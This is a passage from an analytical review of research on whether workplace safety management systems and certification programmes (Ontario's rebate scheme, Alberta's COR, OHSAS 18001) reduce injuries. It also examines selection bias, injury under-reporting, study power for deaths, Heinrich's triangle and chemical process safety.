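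### Ontario's rebate programme during the pandemic

Ontario's insurer for work injuries, the Workplace Safety and Insurance Board, launched the Health and Safety Excellence program in November 2019. A firm picks safety topics from a list of about 40, puts each into practice and submits evidence. It receives a premium rebate and a badge as it goes, without having to complete a whole management system or earn a certificate. A consultant quoted in The Safety Mag's *Five years of data shows Ontario safety program is cutting injuries* (2026) describes the program as a bridge between legal compliance and full certification.

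Sivaraj and colleagues followed 1,680 firms that joined in the first 17 months. They matched each one to a firm that never joined, based on size band, broad industry and whether the firm had any lost-time claims in the three years before. They left out firms with COR. The pandemic began within months of the launch, so they counted lost-time claims both with and without COVID-19 cases. The table gives the IRR for the whole follow-up period, with its 95% confidence interval.

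| Firms | All lost-time claims | Without COVID-19 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Joined by March 2020 | 1.03 (0.90–1.17) | 0.91 (0.84–1.00) |
| Joined April 2020 to March 2021 | 0.89 (0.76–1.03) | 0.89 (0.82–0.98) |
| Manufacturing | 0.83 (0.72–0.96) | 0.81 (0.68–0.96) |
| Services | 0.92 (0.81–1.05) | 0.91 (0.81–1.02) |
| Construction | 0.97 (0.78–1.20) | 0.91 (0.76–1.09) |
| Healthcare | 1.13 (0.94–1.37) | 1.11 (0.95–1.29) |

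With all claims included, neither group of joiners shows a clear effect. With COVID-19 claims excluded, injuries fell about 10% further in both groups than in their matches. Excluding those claims is reasonable because a programme about machine guards and ladders was unlikely to prevent COVID-19. For the later joiners, the exclusion narrowed the interval but left the estimate unchanged. For the earlier joiners, it changed the estimate from a 3% increase to a 9% reduction.

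The 19% reduction in manufacturing needs more careful interpretation. Sivaraj and colleagues published 58 estimates broken down by joining date, industry and year of follow-up, and further sets by firm size and previous experience. If the programme had no effect, about three of the 58 would be statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Fifteen were significant. Fourteen of these were reductions, including eight in manufacturing. The other was a 41% relative increase in healthcare claims in the fourth year, with COVID-19 cases included.

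Chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, even though many of the estimates overlap and would tend to be wrong together. Taken alone, the overall 19% reduction would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing four industries. The reduction in manufacturing's fourth year, 26% when COVID-19 claims are excluded, would still be significant after a correction for all 58 estimates.

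The estimated reduction in injuries was 19% in manufacturing and 9% in construction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The interval for construction runs from 24% fewer injuries to 9% more, so these results don't show that the programme works in factories but not on building sites. The gap between manufacturing and healthcare is too large to be explained by chance, but conditions in hospitals and care homes made these years a poor test of a safety programme.

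Industry patterns in the other studies are no firmer. In Ontario, COR appeared to work only in construction, while the province's rebate programme had its clearest effect in manufacturing. Manufacturing also had good results in Alberta and in the later British Columbia study, so there is some reason to think that these systems suit factories. For most other industries, the results differ so much between studies that an employer could learn little from them.

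A research group led by McLeod at the University of British Columbia carried out all of these Canadian studies. It used the same basic method each time, with funding or data from the agencies that run the programmes. A flaw in that method would affect every study, so together they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be.

### Smaller and older studies

In an earlier systematic review, published in 2007, Robson and colleagues examined 13 studies of safety management systems. Most results were favourable, but as McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues report, the designs were too weak for a firm conclusion. Many studies had no comparison group, and some covered only one workplace.

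Lo and colleagues' study was among the first large ones to follow certified firms against a comparison group. They searched company websites, annual reports and news for every listed US manufacturer and found 211 with a usable date for their first OHSAS 18001 certificate. They used the year two before certification as the baseline so that the effect would include preparation for the audit. From then until the year of certification, the certified firms' safety record improved significantly more than the comparison firms' did.

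Lo and colleagues measured a firm's safety record by the number of safety violations government inspectors found per 10,000 employees. Two years before certification, the certified firms averaged 0.089 a year. At that rate, a company with 10,000 workers would have one violation about every 11 years, so a few inspections could change the result. The measure also depends on how often inspectors visit, and it doesn't count injuries. The researchers matched the comparison firms on industry, size and profitability rather than safety record because they didn't have the resources to collect safety data for all listed firms. The two groups still had similar violation rates at the start, both well below the industry average of 0.641.

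Studies in Spain suggest that certification lowers accident rates, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Abad, Lafuente and Vilajosana (2013) found that firms with OHSAS 18001 had lower accident rates and that the advantage grew with each year of certification. *Analysis of the relationship between the adoption of the OHSAS 18001* (Lafuente and Abad, 2018) covers 149 firms from 2006 to 2009, using accident data from an insurer and certification dates from AENOR. Only 32 of the firms were uncertified, and about half of the certified ones had adopted the standard in 2008, which left little time to observe its effects.

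Lafuente and Abad estimate that adoption reduced the accident rate by 13.75 percentage points. This can't be literally true, because the average rate ranged from 5.7 accidents per 100 workers in professional services to 10.7 in construction. The figure may be a difference in yearly percentage change, since the model uses year-to-year changes. Sivaraj and colleagues put the Spanish effect at only 1.5%. As in several of the Canadian studies, the results varied by industry. Adoption was associated with fewer accidents in manufacturing and professional services but not in construction.

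In the Spanish study, firms with more accidents and a larger share of serious ones were more likely to adopt the standard, the reverse of the American pattern. These firms have more to gain from a safety system, but they are also more likely to have just had an unusually bad year, which would make the standard look more effective than it is.

A study of six factories in Iran shows how hard it is to interpret a single firm's history. Ghahramani and Summala (2015), in *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury rate*, collected data on 998 lost-time injuries over 11 years from three certified and three uncertified companies. At one certified company, the average rate dropped from 15.9 injuries per 100 workers before certification to 4.9 afterward. At the other two it barely changed, going from 4.1 to 3.8 and from 3.1 to 3.2. Across all six companies, the researchers found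 no significant effect of certification.

The successful company's improvement is harder to credit to the certificate because its injury rate was already falling, from 20.3 in 1999 to 18.5 in 2000 and 15.9 in 2001. The rate then fell faster, to 9.4 in 2002, the year of certification, and 6.2 in 2003. Good preparation for the audit would produce this faster decline, but a new manager or a new production line could have done the same. The rate at one of the uncertified companies also fell, from 11.7 in 2000 to 1.0 in 2009.

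### Firms that were about to improve anyway

Matched studies pair firms by size, industry and past injuries, but their data don't show whether a firm's managers had just decided to take safety seriously. Suppose a worker loses an arm, and a new chief executive then arrives, replaces the old presses and applies for a certificate. If nothing similar happens at the matched firm, the whole fall in injuries appears in the study as an effect of certification.

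This hidden motive would have to be common to explain the results. Suppose, as an invented example, that such a change of heart cuts a firm's injuries by 30%, whether or not the firm is certified, and that it happens in 10% of uncertified firms. If certification itself had no effect, the change would have to happen in about 55% of certified firms to produce Alberta's 14% reduction. If it happened in a third of them, it would account for about half of the reduction. Neither share seems absurd for firms that volunteered for a safety programme.

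McLeod and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the Alberta report, writing that they "cannot rule out that certification served as a marker for existing OHS practices" (occupational health and safety) or for other factors that lowered injuries once a firm was certified. McLeod said the design of the first British Columbia study could not show whether the programme had caused the lower rates. Presenting the Ontario rebate programme in May 2026, McLeod named commitment as one of three reasons for its results and, according to The Safety Mag, described signing up as a signal of the organisation's intent. The matching cannot account for that intent, and a committed firm might have acted on it in another way without the programme.

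Some of the American results fit the same explanation. In the firms that Lo and colleagues studied, safety improved, and profitability and labour productivity also began to rise relative to comparison firms between two years and one year before certification. Lo and colleagues attribute this to the new safety system and point out that the firms showed no unusual gains in the year before that. But a safety system that is still being built seems unlikely to raise profits. If new managers reorganised the whole company and sought a certificate as part of that, it would explain why safety, profitability and productivity improved together.

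In Ontario's rebate programme, firms that completed at least one action plan had 9% fewer injuries than expected, excluding COVID-19 claims. This could mean that doing the work matters more than enrolling, or equally that the keener firms finished their plans. Sivaraj and colleagues accept that firms which enrol may already have more resources and a stronger emphasis on safety.

Results from Alberta's small-employer certificate are some evidence that the programme itself reduces injuries. Holders of this certificate also volunteered, and presumably some of them had also resolved to do better. If motivation alone reduced injuries, their rates should have fallen too, but the researchers found little or no change. These firms did not have a full system or an outside audit. The comparison is imperfect, because a roofer with four employees may apply mainly to please a client, whereas a manufacturer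 with 400 may have a safety department pressing for change.

The objection is also weaker where buyers require certification. When the city of Toronto or an oil company requires COR from its contractors, some of them get certified without becoming more committed to safety. If their injuries still fall, more of the decline can be attributed to the system. None of the studies separates these firms from the rest. Doing so would raise another problem, because winning a contract from a large public client can change the work a firm does. A builder might move from houses to transit stations, where the client enforces its own safety rules.

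A better comparison group would help more than finer matching. The Ontario rebate study compared firms that joined early with firms that still had not joined by the end of 2024, which may be the least interested firms. Researchers could instead compare early joiners with firms that joined three or four years later, using the years before the later group enrolled. Both groups would then consist of firms that wanted to take part, though perhaps at different times. Where a programme has more applicants than places, allocating the first places by lottery would also address this difference in timing.

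## How recorded injuries can fall without safer work

These studies count injury records rather than injuries, a problem that even a lottery would not solve. An unreported injury looks the same in the data as one that never happened, and an injury that a firm classifies as milder than it was looks like an improvement. A reporting artifact is a change in the record that comes only from how people report or classify injuries.

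### From the accident to the statistic

Suppose a warehouse worker strains their back lifting a crate. For the strain to count as a lost-time injury in a study, the worker has to report it, the supervisor has to send the worker home instead of finding them lighter work, and someone in the office has to record it. If the data come from an insurer, the insurer also has to accept the claim. A certified firm may act differently from an uncertified one at each step.

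Many workers don't report their injuries. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 US studies in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*. Across these studies, between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported an injury or illness to managers or claimed compensation for it. The lowest figure came from carpentry apprentices asked about any work injury they had ever had, and the highest from nursing-home workers asked about compensation claims for recent back pain. Some workers feared the consequences of reporting, while others found the process a nuisance or thought getting hurt was part of the job.

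A safety system could make workers more willing to report injuries. ISO 45001 requires managers to protect workers who do. In one reviewed study of 390 janitors, safety training was associated with more compensation claims. A newly certified firm may therefore record more injuries without having become more dangerous.

If a supervisor has a worker with a strain spend the next week checking labels at a desk, the strain is a modified-duty case, not a lost-time injury. Firms with an active return-to-work programme have such jobs ready. *Is the Apparent Decrease in Injury and Illness Rates in Construction* (Welch, Dong and colleagues, 2007) describes a large building site with such a programme. The site's official log contained only 27% of the recordable injuries that had sent workers to an emergency room. Many of the injuries that appeared in first-aid records but not in the log were minor and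 had caused no lost working time.

Record keeping is often poor too. *The Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses Respondent Follow-Up Survey* (Rogers, 2020) reports on interviews with 1,852 US workplaces that had taken part in the federal injury survey. All had been required to keep an injury log, but only an estimated 43% did. The share was 41% among small workplaces and 85% among large ones.

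The interviewers also described an employee who sprains an ankle on a Friday, whose doctor prescribes two days off, and who returns on Monday as scheduled. The employer should record two days away from work, because weekends count. Only 56% of workplaces recognised the sprain as a recordable injury, and more than half of those workplaces wrongly said it involved no days away. An auditor will want to see records, so a firm that starts its first proper log while preparing for certification may seem to have a sudden rise in injuries.

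Insurance data have different gaps. Employers can contest a claim, or keep paying the injured worker's salary so that the insurer has no lost wages to replace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* gives continued salary as a possible reason why some lost-time injuries are not recorded as lost-time injuries in compensation records. If the manager a firm hires to run its new safety system also handles claims more actively, its lost-time claims could fall even if the work is no safer.

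### Alberta's modified-duty cases

Lost-time injuries in Alberta's certified firms fell 14% further than in matched firms, but disabling injuries, which also include modified-duty cases, fell only 3% further. Suppose a group of firms would have had 60 lost-time injuries and 40 modified-duty cases without certification. A 14% reduction takes lost-time injuries from 60 to about 52, and a 3% reduction takes the total from 100 to 97. That leaves about 45 modified-duty cases, five more than without certification. So of the eight injuries no longer recorded as lost-time, about five are recorded as modified duty instead, and only three are in neither category.

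*An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* offers two explanations for the reduction in lost-time injuries. Certification may have made injuries less severe, so that a fall sprains a wrist instead of breaking it. Or injuries may be as severe as before, with firms now better at finding light work for injured workers (modified duty), so fewer of them miss work. The researchers conclude that more modified duty explains some of the reduction. Firms were not necessarily gaming the figures, since the province designed the programme to improve disability management as well as prevention, but giving injured workers light work does not prevent their injuries.

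The researchers also estimated the effect on modified-duty cases alone. The table gives the incidence rate ratio for each period.

| Period | Lost-time injuries | Modified duty only | All disabling injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | 0.88 | 1.47 | 1.04 |
| 2006–2010 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 0.98 |
| 2011–2015 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

In the first period there is no sign that certification prevented disabling injuries. Lost-time injuries fell 12%, but modified-duty cases rose 47% and the total went up slightly. The results for the last period are much better. Starting from the same 60 lost-time injuries and 40 modified-duty cases, lost-time injuries would fall to 47 and modified-duty cases to 39, for a total of about 87. Moving cases between the two categories would not change the total, so it cannot explain the drop of 13.

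Some cases may still have moved from lost time to modified duty in the last period. If certification had cut both categories by 13%, there would have been 52 lost-time injuries and 35 modified-duty cases, so four or five cases could have changed category. The combined fall of 13% is therefore a safer estimate of prevention than the 21% fall in lost-time injuries alone. Even 13% would be too high if some injuries were instead recorded as medical treatment with no change of duties, because neither category includes those.

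The certified US workplaces that Viswanathan and colleagues studied did not follow Alberta's pattern. Their cases with a job transfer or restricted work fell slightly more than their cases of all kinds. Restricted-work cases should have increased if these workplaces had mainly been turning lost-time injuries into them.

In Ontario, lost-time claims fell 28% further in certified firms, while claims without lost time did not change. If firms had only relabelled their claims, 28 of every 100 lost-time claims would have become claims without lost time. Claims without lost time would then have risen by more than 8%, the upper end of their confidence interval, unless they had initially outnumbered lost-time claims by at least 3.5 to 1.

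Reclassification also seems too small to explain the long fall in recorded injuries in US construction. Welch and colleagues report that injuries with days away from work fell from 5.3 to 2.6 per 100 full-time workers between 1992 and 2003, while restricted-work cases rose from 0.7 to 1.2 per 100 between 1990 and 2000. The periods differ a little, but the rise of 0.5 is only about a fifth of the fall of 2.7. They also suspected other reporting changes, partly because the death rate fell by only 16% while the rate of injuries with days away from work halved. They estimated that at least 14% of construction employers in Massachusetts wrongly classed some workers as independent contractors, whose injuries don't go on the employer's log.

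### Bias in either direction

Under-reporting distorts a before-and-after comparison only if the share of injuries that people report changes. The relationship is

recorded ratio = true ratio × (share reported after ÷ share reported before).

The table shows what this does to an invented firm that starts with 100 injuries, half of which reach the record.

| | True injuries | Share reported | Recorded injuries |
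|---|---|---|---|
| Before certification | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| After: safer work, better reporting | 80 | 62.5% | 50 |
| After: no safer, worse reporting | 100 | 40% | 40 |

In the second row, injuries fall by 20%, but the recorded number stays the same because workers report more of them. In the third row, recorded injuries fall by 20% even though the work has not changed.

The Alberta researchers correctly point out that under-reporting could have exaggerated their result only if firms hid a larger share of injuries while certified than before. But the change would not have to be large. If certified firms had previously reported 80% of their lost-time injuries, a drop to 69% would produce the whole 14% reduction, provided reporting at the matched firms stayed the same.

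US research suggests that the share of injuries that gets reported is often far below 80%. Researchers in the mid-2000s compared the federal employer survey with state compensation records and estimated that the survey missed between 20% and 70% of cases, depending on the state and the method. Other researchers concluded that the undercount was small. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that the two systems define injuries differently, and that many states pay for lost wages only after a waiting period of several days. In some comparisons, researchers could use at most about a quarter of the survey cases.

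Compensation data are also incomplete. According to an earlier six-state study cited in *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments Made*, the federal survey missed almost 340,000 lost-time injuries and the compensation systems missed more than 180,000. About 69,000 of these injuries appeared in neither.

Employers also fail to report injuries serious enough for a hospital stay. US employers must tell the safety regulator within 24 hours when a work injury puts someone in hospital overnight. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) compared these reports with records from all 134 hospitals in Michigan for 2016 to 2018. Employers had reported 44% of the 2,887 injured workers who appeared in at least one source, but only 611 (27%) of the 2,238 whom hospitals had reported. The 27% figure is the better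 estimate of the share employers report if appearing in one source makes an injury neither more nor less likely to appear in the other.

This evidence shows that reporting could easily shift by enough to matter, but it doesn't show which way certification shifts it. The best clue comes from Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), who studied 38 contractors on a large construction site in the north-western United States. They compared each contractor's official injury log with medical claims under the site's shared insurance, and surveyed workers about safety climate, meaning how seriously people at the firm seemed to take safety. Contractors with a poor climate had left 81% of recordable injuries off their logs, compared with 47% for those with a good climate.

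A contractor whose safety climate improved from poor to good would go from logging 19% of its injuries to logging 53%. It could halve its injuries and still log more than before. If certification improves the safety climate, studies based on employers' logs probably understate its benefit. That improvement may be slight, however, since certified Korean factories scored only a little higher on safety leadership than the uncertified factories they were matched with.

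*Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement* (Probst, 2015) surveyed 1,238 employees at 33 organisations and found that how supervisors enforced safety rules predicted unreported accidents more consistently than the organisation's overall safety climate did. A firm can therefore obtain a certificate without much effect on reporting if its supervisors keep treating injured workers as they did before.

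### Rebates, bonuses and contract rules

Alberta's insurer expected to pay certified firms more than C$72 million in premium rebates for 2016. A certified firm can earn a rebate by lowering its claim costs, and the rebate is the same whether the firm prevents injuries, brings injured workers back sooner on light duties, or discourages claims. Uncertified firms can also receive premium discounts and surcharges, so certification may mainly strengthen an existing incentive.

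A study of farms by Rautiainen and colleagues suggests that such incentives can affect reporting. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* reports that, in this study, an insurance premium incentive reduced compensation claims overall but not claims for injuries that disabled someone for 30 days or more. If the farms had become safer, claims for these serious injuries should have fallen too. Farmers who stopped claiming for small injuries would produce this pattern, since few people would forgo compensation for a month off work.

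McLeod named financial incentives as one reason the effect of COR differs between provinces, according to ConstructConnect. McLeod put the reduction in Saskatchewan at about 20%, between Alberta's and Ontario's. If rebates mainly discourage small claims, minor injuries should fall more than severe ones where rebates are generous, and the difference should be smaller where rebates are less generous. Researchers could test this with the provincial data.

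Some employers pay workers a bonus when nobody gets hurt. Of 135 US plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters in a survey covered by ENR's *Construction Injuries Still Are Under-Reported*, 27% had failed to report an injury at some point. Most said the injury was too small to bother with, but some feared losing a safety reward. In the survey of carpentry apprentices in Kyung and colleagues' review, however, reporting was more common where employers rewarded injury-free work and less common where they disciplined injured workers. Bonuses may discourage reporting less than critics fear, but employers who pay them may also treat injured workers better in other ways, which could explain the higher reporting.

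Clients also put pressure on contractors to keep their recorded injuries low. Suppose a client accepts bids only from firms with a recordable rate of 3.0 or less. A single recordable injury in a year gives a contractor with 30 full-time workers a rate of 3.3, which is over the limit. ISHN's *Motivation runs strong to under-report injuries*, an opinion piece, argues that such rules have encouraged under-reporting for decades, but adds that nobody had properly studied this. Certification could ease the pressure if clients accept a certificate instead of a low injury rate. If they require both, a newly certified contractor that starts bidding for their work has more reason than before to keep injuries off its log.

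An incentive can also reward reporting. *Effectiveness of employer financial incentives in reducing time to report worker injury* describes a rebate that South Australia gave employers from 2009 if they lodged a claim within two working days of learning of an injury. Employers who hid an injury could not get the rebate, which could cover the first two weeks of the injured worker's replacement wages. The employer would otherwise have had to pay those wages.

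### Injuries that are harder to hide

One remedy is to concentrate on serious injuries, which seem less likely to go unrecorded. Welch and colleagues found that compensation claims during the construction of Denver's airport showed 32.7 injuries per 100 workers, while federal figures for the same types of construction ranged from 11.8 to 13. For lost-time injuries the gap was much smaller, at 6.3 against 4.9 to 6.1. The definitions did not match exactly, but that cannot explain so large a difference for minor injuries. *Characterising the Burden of Work-Related Injuries in South Australia* reports that in Australia in 2010, 36% of workers injured on the job received compensation, but 80% of those who lost more than a week of work did.

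Several certification studies counted serious injuries separately. In the first British Columbia study, serious injuries in construction fell by 16%, compared with 12% for a broader group of disability and fatal claims. In forestry the figures were 21% and 16%. If certified firms had mainly been suppressing small claims, serious injuries should have fallen less than the broader group. In Ontario, the reduction was smaller for high-impact injuries than for all lost-time claims, but both confidence intervals are wide enough that the true effects could be equal. The Danish researchers found no effect of certification on severe accidents.

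Serious injuries are also rarer, so a study needs more firms to detect a change. And as the Michigan figures show, employers sometimes fail to report even injuries that put a worker in hospital overnight. Linking the list of certified firms to hospital records is a stronger check, because those records don't depend on what the firm chooses to write down. The Alberta study used only compensation claims, although earlier research in British Columbia had found that compensation data missed some deaths and hospitalised injuries that appeared in coroners' and hospital records. The American study used the federal survey, which relies on employers' own accounts.

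Linking records takes a lot of work because hospitals often record only that a workers' compensation insurer is paying, and may not know who the employer is. In Michigan, staff contacted patients to find out, but still could not identify every workplace.

Researchers could also ask workers directly about injuries and keep their answers from their employers. *Overview of the Results of the Household Survey of Occupational Injuries* (Yu and Monaco, 2020) describes a telephone survey that the Bureau of Labor Statistics tried in 2017 and 2018. Of 4,133 eligible people, 756 reported a work injury or illness in the past year. Two specialists who read the descriptions agreed that 145 of these met the federal definition of a recordable case, but they disagreed about another 24%. Yu and Monaco therefore warn against comparing the results with the employer survey. A study of certification would not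 need that comparison. It could ask workers at certified and uncertified firms the same questions before and after certification, then check their answers against each firm's log to see whether the injuries or only the records had changed.

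## Deaths and major accidents

Deaths at work are even harder to leave unrecorded than serious injuries, but they are so rare that a few can decide a study's result, as they did in the Spanish and Korean surveys. Explosions and fires that kill dozens of people are rarer still, and they are the accidents that refinery and chemical plant managers most need to prevent.

### How large a study of deaths would have to be

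Suppose certification cuts deaths by 20%, and researchers compare two equally large groups of workers, one at certified firms and one at uncertified firms. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance threshold.

If they expect E deaths in the uncertified group, they expect r × E in the certified group, where r is 0.8. The expected difference is E(1 − r). Chance makes this difference vary with a standard deviation of √(E(1 + r)), because the variance of a count of rare, independent events equals its average. To meet both conditions, the expected difference has to be 1.960 + 0.842 = 2.802 standard deviations. Solving for E gives

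E = 2.802² × (1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)² = 7.85 × 1.8 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 354.

The researchers therefore need enough workers to expect about 354 deaths in the uncertified group. If certification halved the rate, 48 expected events would be enough. The table shows how many worker-years each group needs in both cases.

| Outcome | Yearly rate | Worker-years per group, 20% fall | Worker-years per group, 50% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
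| Lost-time injury | 1 per 100 workers | 35,400 | 4,800 |
| Death | 3.5 per 100,000 workers | 10.1 million | 1.4 million |

A study of lost-time injuries could reach 35,400 worker-years by following 36 factories with 200 workers each for five years. A study of deaths would have to follow about 5,000 certified factories of that size for ten years, and as many uncertified ones. A difference-in-differences study would need even more, because the death rates before certification are uncertain too.

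The formula also assumes that workers die independently of one another. But an explosion that kills 15 people is one event, so researchers should count fatal accidents instead of deaths, which gives a smaller count.

A record of no deaths is weaker evidence of safety than a firm may think. If the chance of a death is p in each worker-year, the chance of none in n worker-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

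A factory with 200 workers and no deaths in ten years has a record of 2,000 worker-years. The upper bound on its death rate is 3 ÷ 2,000, or 150 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, which is 43 times the US average. The factory would need more than 400 years without a death to show that it was safer than average. Thirty years without an explosion at a refinery rules out only a risk above about one in ten a year.

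### Heinrich's triangle

Safety managers have long tried to get around this problem by using minor injuries as a guide to serious ones. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who worked with insurance data, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Drawn as layers, the numbers form a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many managers concluded that reducing the accidents at the base would also reduce the major injuries at the top.

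That conclusion holds only if small and large accidents have the same causes. This may well be true in a warehouse where people fall from ladders, since a fall can bruise a knee or break a neck, and a better ladder prevents both. But a chemical plant whose 30 minor injuries a year all come from slips, cuts and lifting could eliminate every one of them and still have a storage tank with a faulty level gauge.

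Heinrich's critics also point out that the original data are lost, so nobody can check the ratio. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested the broader idea on 27,446 US mines by checking whether a mine with more accidents of a given kind in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. The data include 668 cases between 2000 and 2012 in which a mine had at least one death in a year, making this one of the few datasets large enough to test the idea.

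The table shows how much the odds of a death rose with each additional event in the previous year. In the last column, Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and for the other kinds of event.

| One more of these events | Odds ratio, unadjusted | Odds ratio, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Less serious reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 |
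| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Before adjustment, every kind of event predicted deaths, largely because bigger mines have more events of every kind, including deaths. After adjustment, permanently disabling injuries still predicted deaths, but ordinary lost-day injuries and less serious ones were no longer statistically significant predictors.

Events with no injury also remained significant predictors of deaths. The no-injury events that US mines have to report include roof falls, unplanned explosions of gas or dust, failures of hoisting equipment, and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. These kinds of failure kill miners when someone is in the way. The harm an event could have caused seems to matter more for predicting deaths than the severity of any injury.

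Severity also mattered when Yorio and Moore measured it in lost and restricted days. After adjusting for hours worked, mines with more than 100 such days in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year as mines with none. Mines with 1 to 16 days had about the same odds as mines with none. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), which also uses the US mine data, supports using the triangle at individual mines, with caveats. Using it this way is reasonable if managers concentrate on serious injuries and dangerous failures, but the results give little reason to expect that preventing minor injuries such as cuts will reduce deaths.

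Construction data seem to be stronger evidence against the triangle. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) analysed 15 years of monthly figures from ten companies and found no association between a company's recordable injury rate and deaths. They concluded that recordable injuries and deaths occur for different reasons.

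They also estimated that 96% to 98% of the variation in the recordable rate was random, which weakens that conclusion. By their calculation, a firm with one recordable injury in 200,000 hours could have an underlying rate anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66 per 100 workers. A measure this noisy could not track deaths closely even if the same hazards caused both injuries and deaths, and ten companies may not have had many deaths to track. The study better supports the claim that a client learns little from a contractor's recent injury rate than the claim that injuries and deaths have separate causes.

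### Injury rates and explosions

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid spilled from a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) called it the worst US industrial accident since 1990.

BP then set up an expert panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, distinguished personal safety, which means preventing everyday injuries such as falls and cuts, from process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. In a statement reported by CBS News, the panel said BP had greatly improved its injury rates before the explosion and wrongly took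 this as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. Allford notes in *The process safety audit* that BP's process safety audits mainly checked that the required systems existed.

A company could easily make this mistake. It gets injury figures every month, and fewer injuries soon lower its compensation costs. Money spent replacing an old vent stack may show no return for decades, and nobody will know if it prevents an explosion.

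Texas City alone can't show how common the problem is. Investigators studied the refinery because it had exploded, and many other refineries with equally low injury rates may never have had an explosion. A fair test has to include plants with and without accidents.

Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007) carried out such a test in *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* by joining two sets of US government records for 1996 to 2000. The first contained accident reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required from 15,219 facilities holding large amounts of toxic or flammable chemicals. The second contained the workplace safety regulator's data on ordinary injuries and illnesses. They could match 1,086 facilities, with an average of 404 workers each.

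Facilities with more injuries appeared to have fewer serious chemical accidents. The 53 facilities that had reported a death, an evacuation, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage averaged 2.62 ordinary injuries and illnesses per 100 workers a year, compared with 3.46 at the others.

The likely reason is the type of plant. Poultry processors have many injuries from knives and repetitive work but hold relatively few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants are the reverse. To allow for this, Elliott and colleagues gave each facility a hazard score:

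hazard score = sum over its chemicals of log₂(largest quantity on site ÷ quantity that triggers reporting).

A plant with eight times the reporting quantity of chlorine and twice the reporting quantity of ammonia would score 3 + 1 = 4. Doubling the stock of either chemical would add one point.

Once they adjusted for this score, the researchers found no statistically significant link between a plant's injury rate and its chemical accidents. Plants with more than ten injuries per 100 workers a year also seemed to have more chemical accidents in which someone was hurt, but this could have been chance (p = 0.14). The researchers found a similar pattern in separate analyses of food processors and chemical manufacturers.

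The study was too small to show that there is no link between injury rates and major accidents. Only 95 of the matched facilities had a chemical accident that injured someone. If researchers divided the facilities into two equal groups, one with low injury rates and one with high rates, 95 accidents would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 45% or more. With the 53 facilities in the other category, the difference would have to be about 56% or more. If plants with few injuries were a quarter less likely to have a major accident, the study would probably have missed it.

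A low injury rate is good evidence of process safety only if the two are strongly linked, and the study doesn't show that they are. A very high rate may still be a useful warning. This means we can't assume that the 14% reduction in lost-time injuries in Alberta applies to explosions. A certified system might prevent more than 14% of explosions or none, depending on whether the firm uses it to look for explosion hazards.

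Deadly accidents were too rare, even in this database, for researchers to measure certification's effect on them directly. Over the roughly five years covered, about one facility in 900 reported a chemical accident that killed someone. If half of the 15,219 facilities had been certified and certification had cut such accidents by 20%, researchers would have needed about 210 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

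### Programmes aimed at chemical accidents

The US workplace safety regulator issued a rule in 1992 requiring chemical facilities to run process safety management systems, and the EPA issued its own in 1996. Both rules came with forecasts of significantly fewer accidents, but Elliott and colleagues report that the data did not appear to support those forecasts. They also cite later work showing that injuries from chemical accidents fell between the facilities' first reports to the EPA and those of 2004–2005. Neither result has a good comparison group, because the rules applied to all facilities holding large quantities of the regulated chemicals.

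Many safety professionals blame the disappointing figures on companies that never adopted an "effective" system. They may be right, but testing this requires a definition of "effective" that doesn't depend on whether the plant later had an accident.

The US chemical industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, created a voluntary programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the association must follow codes on process safety, pollution and other subjects. Their chief executives sign annual reports on their firms' performance, and those from leading firms press laggards at regional meetings. Chemical companies outside the association don't have to take part, so members can be compared with non-members.

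Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Their slides on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, give raw rates of 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year for members and 1.12 for non-members. The higher rate among members could mean that joining increased accidents, or that firms with dangerous work were more likely to join.

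To separate the programme's effect from selection, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which is something that influences whether a firm joins but has no other effect on its accidents. They chose the share of a firm's toxic emissions that the law classed as hazardous air pollutants. A firm with a large share had to install expensive pollution controls anyway, so meeting Responsible Care's pollution rules cost it little extra and it was more likely to join. Equipment that removes pollutants from exhaust gas should do nothing to stop a reactor from overheating. If so, any difference in accidents associated with the emissions share must come from membership.

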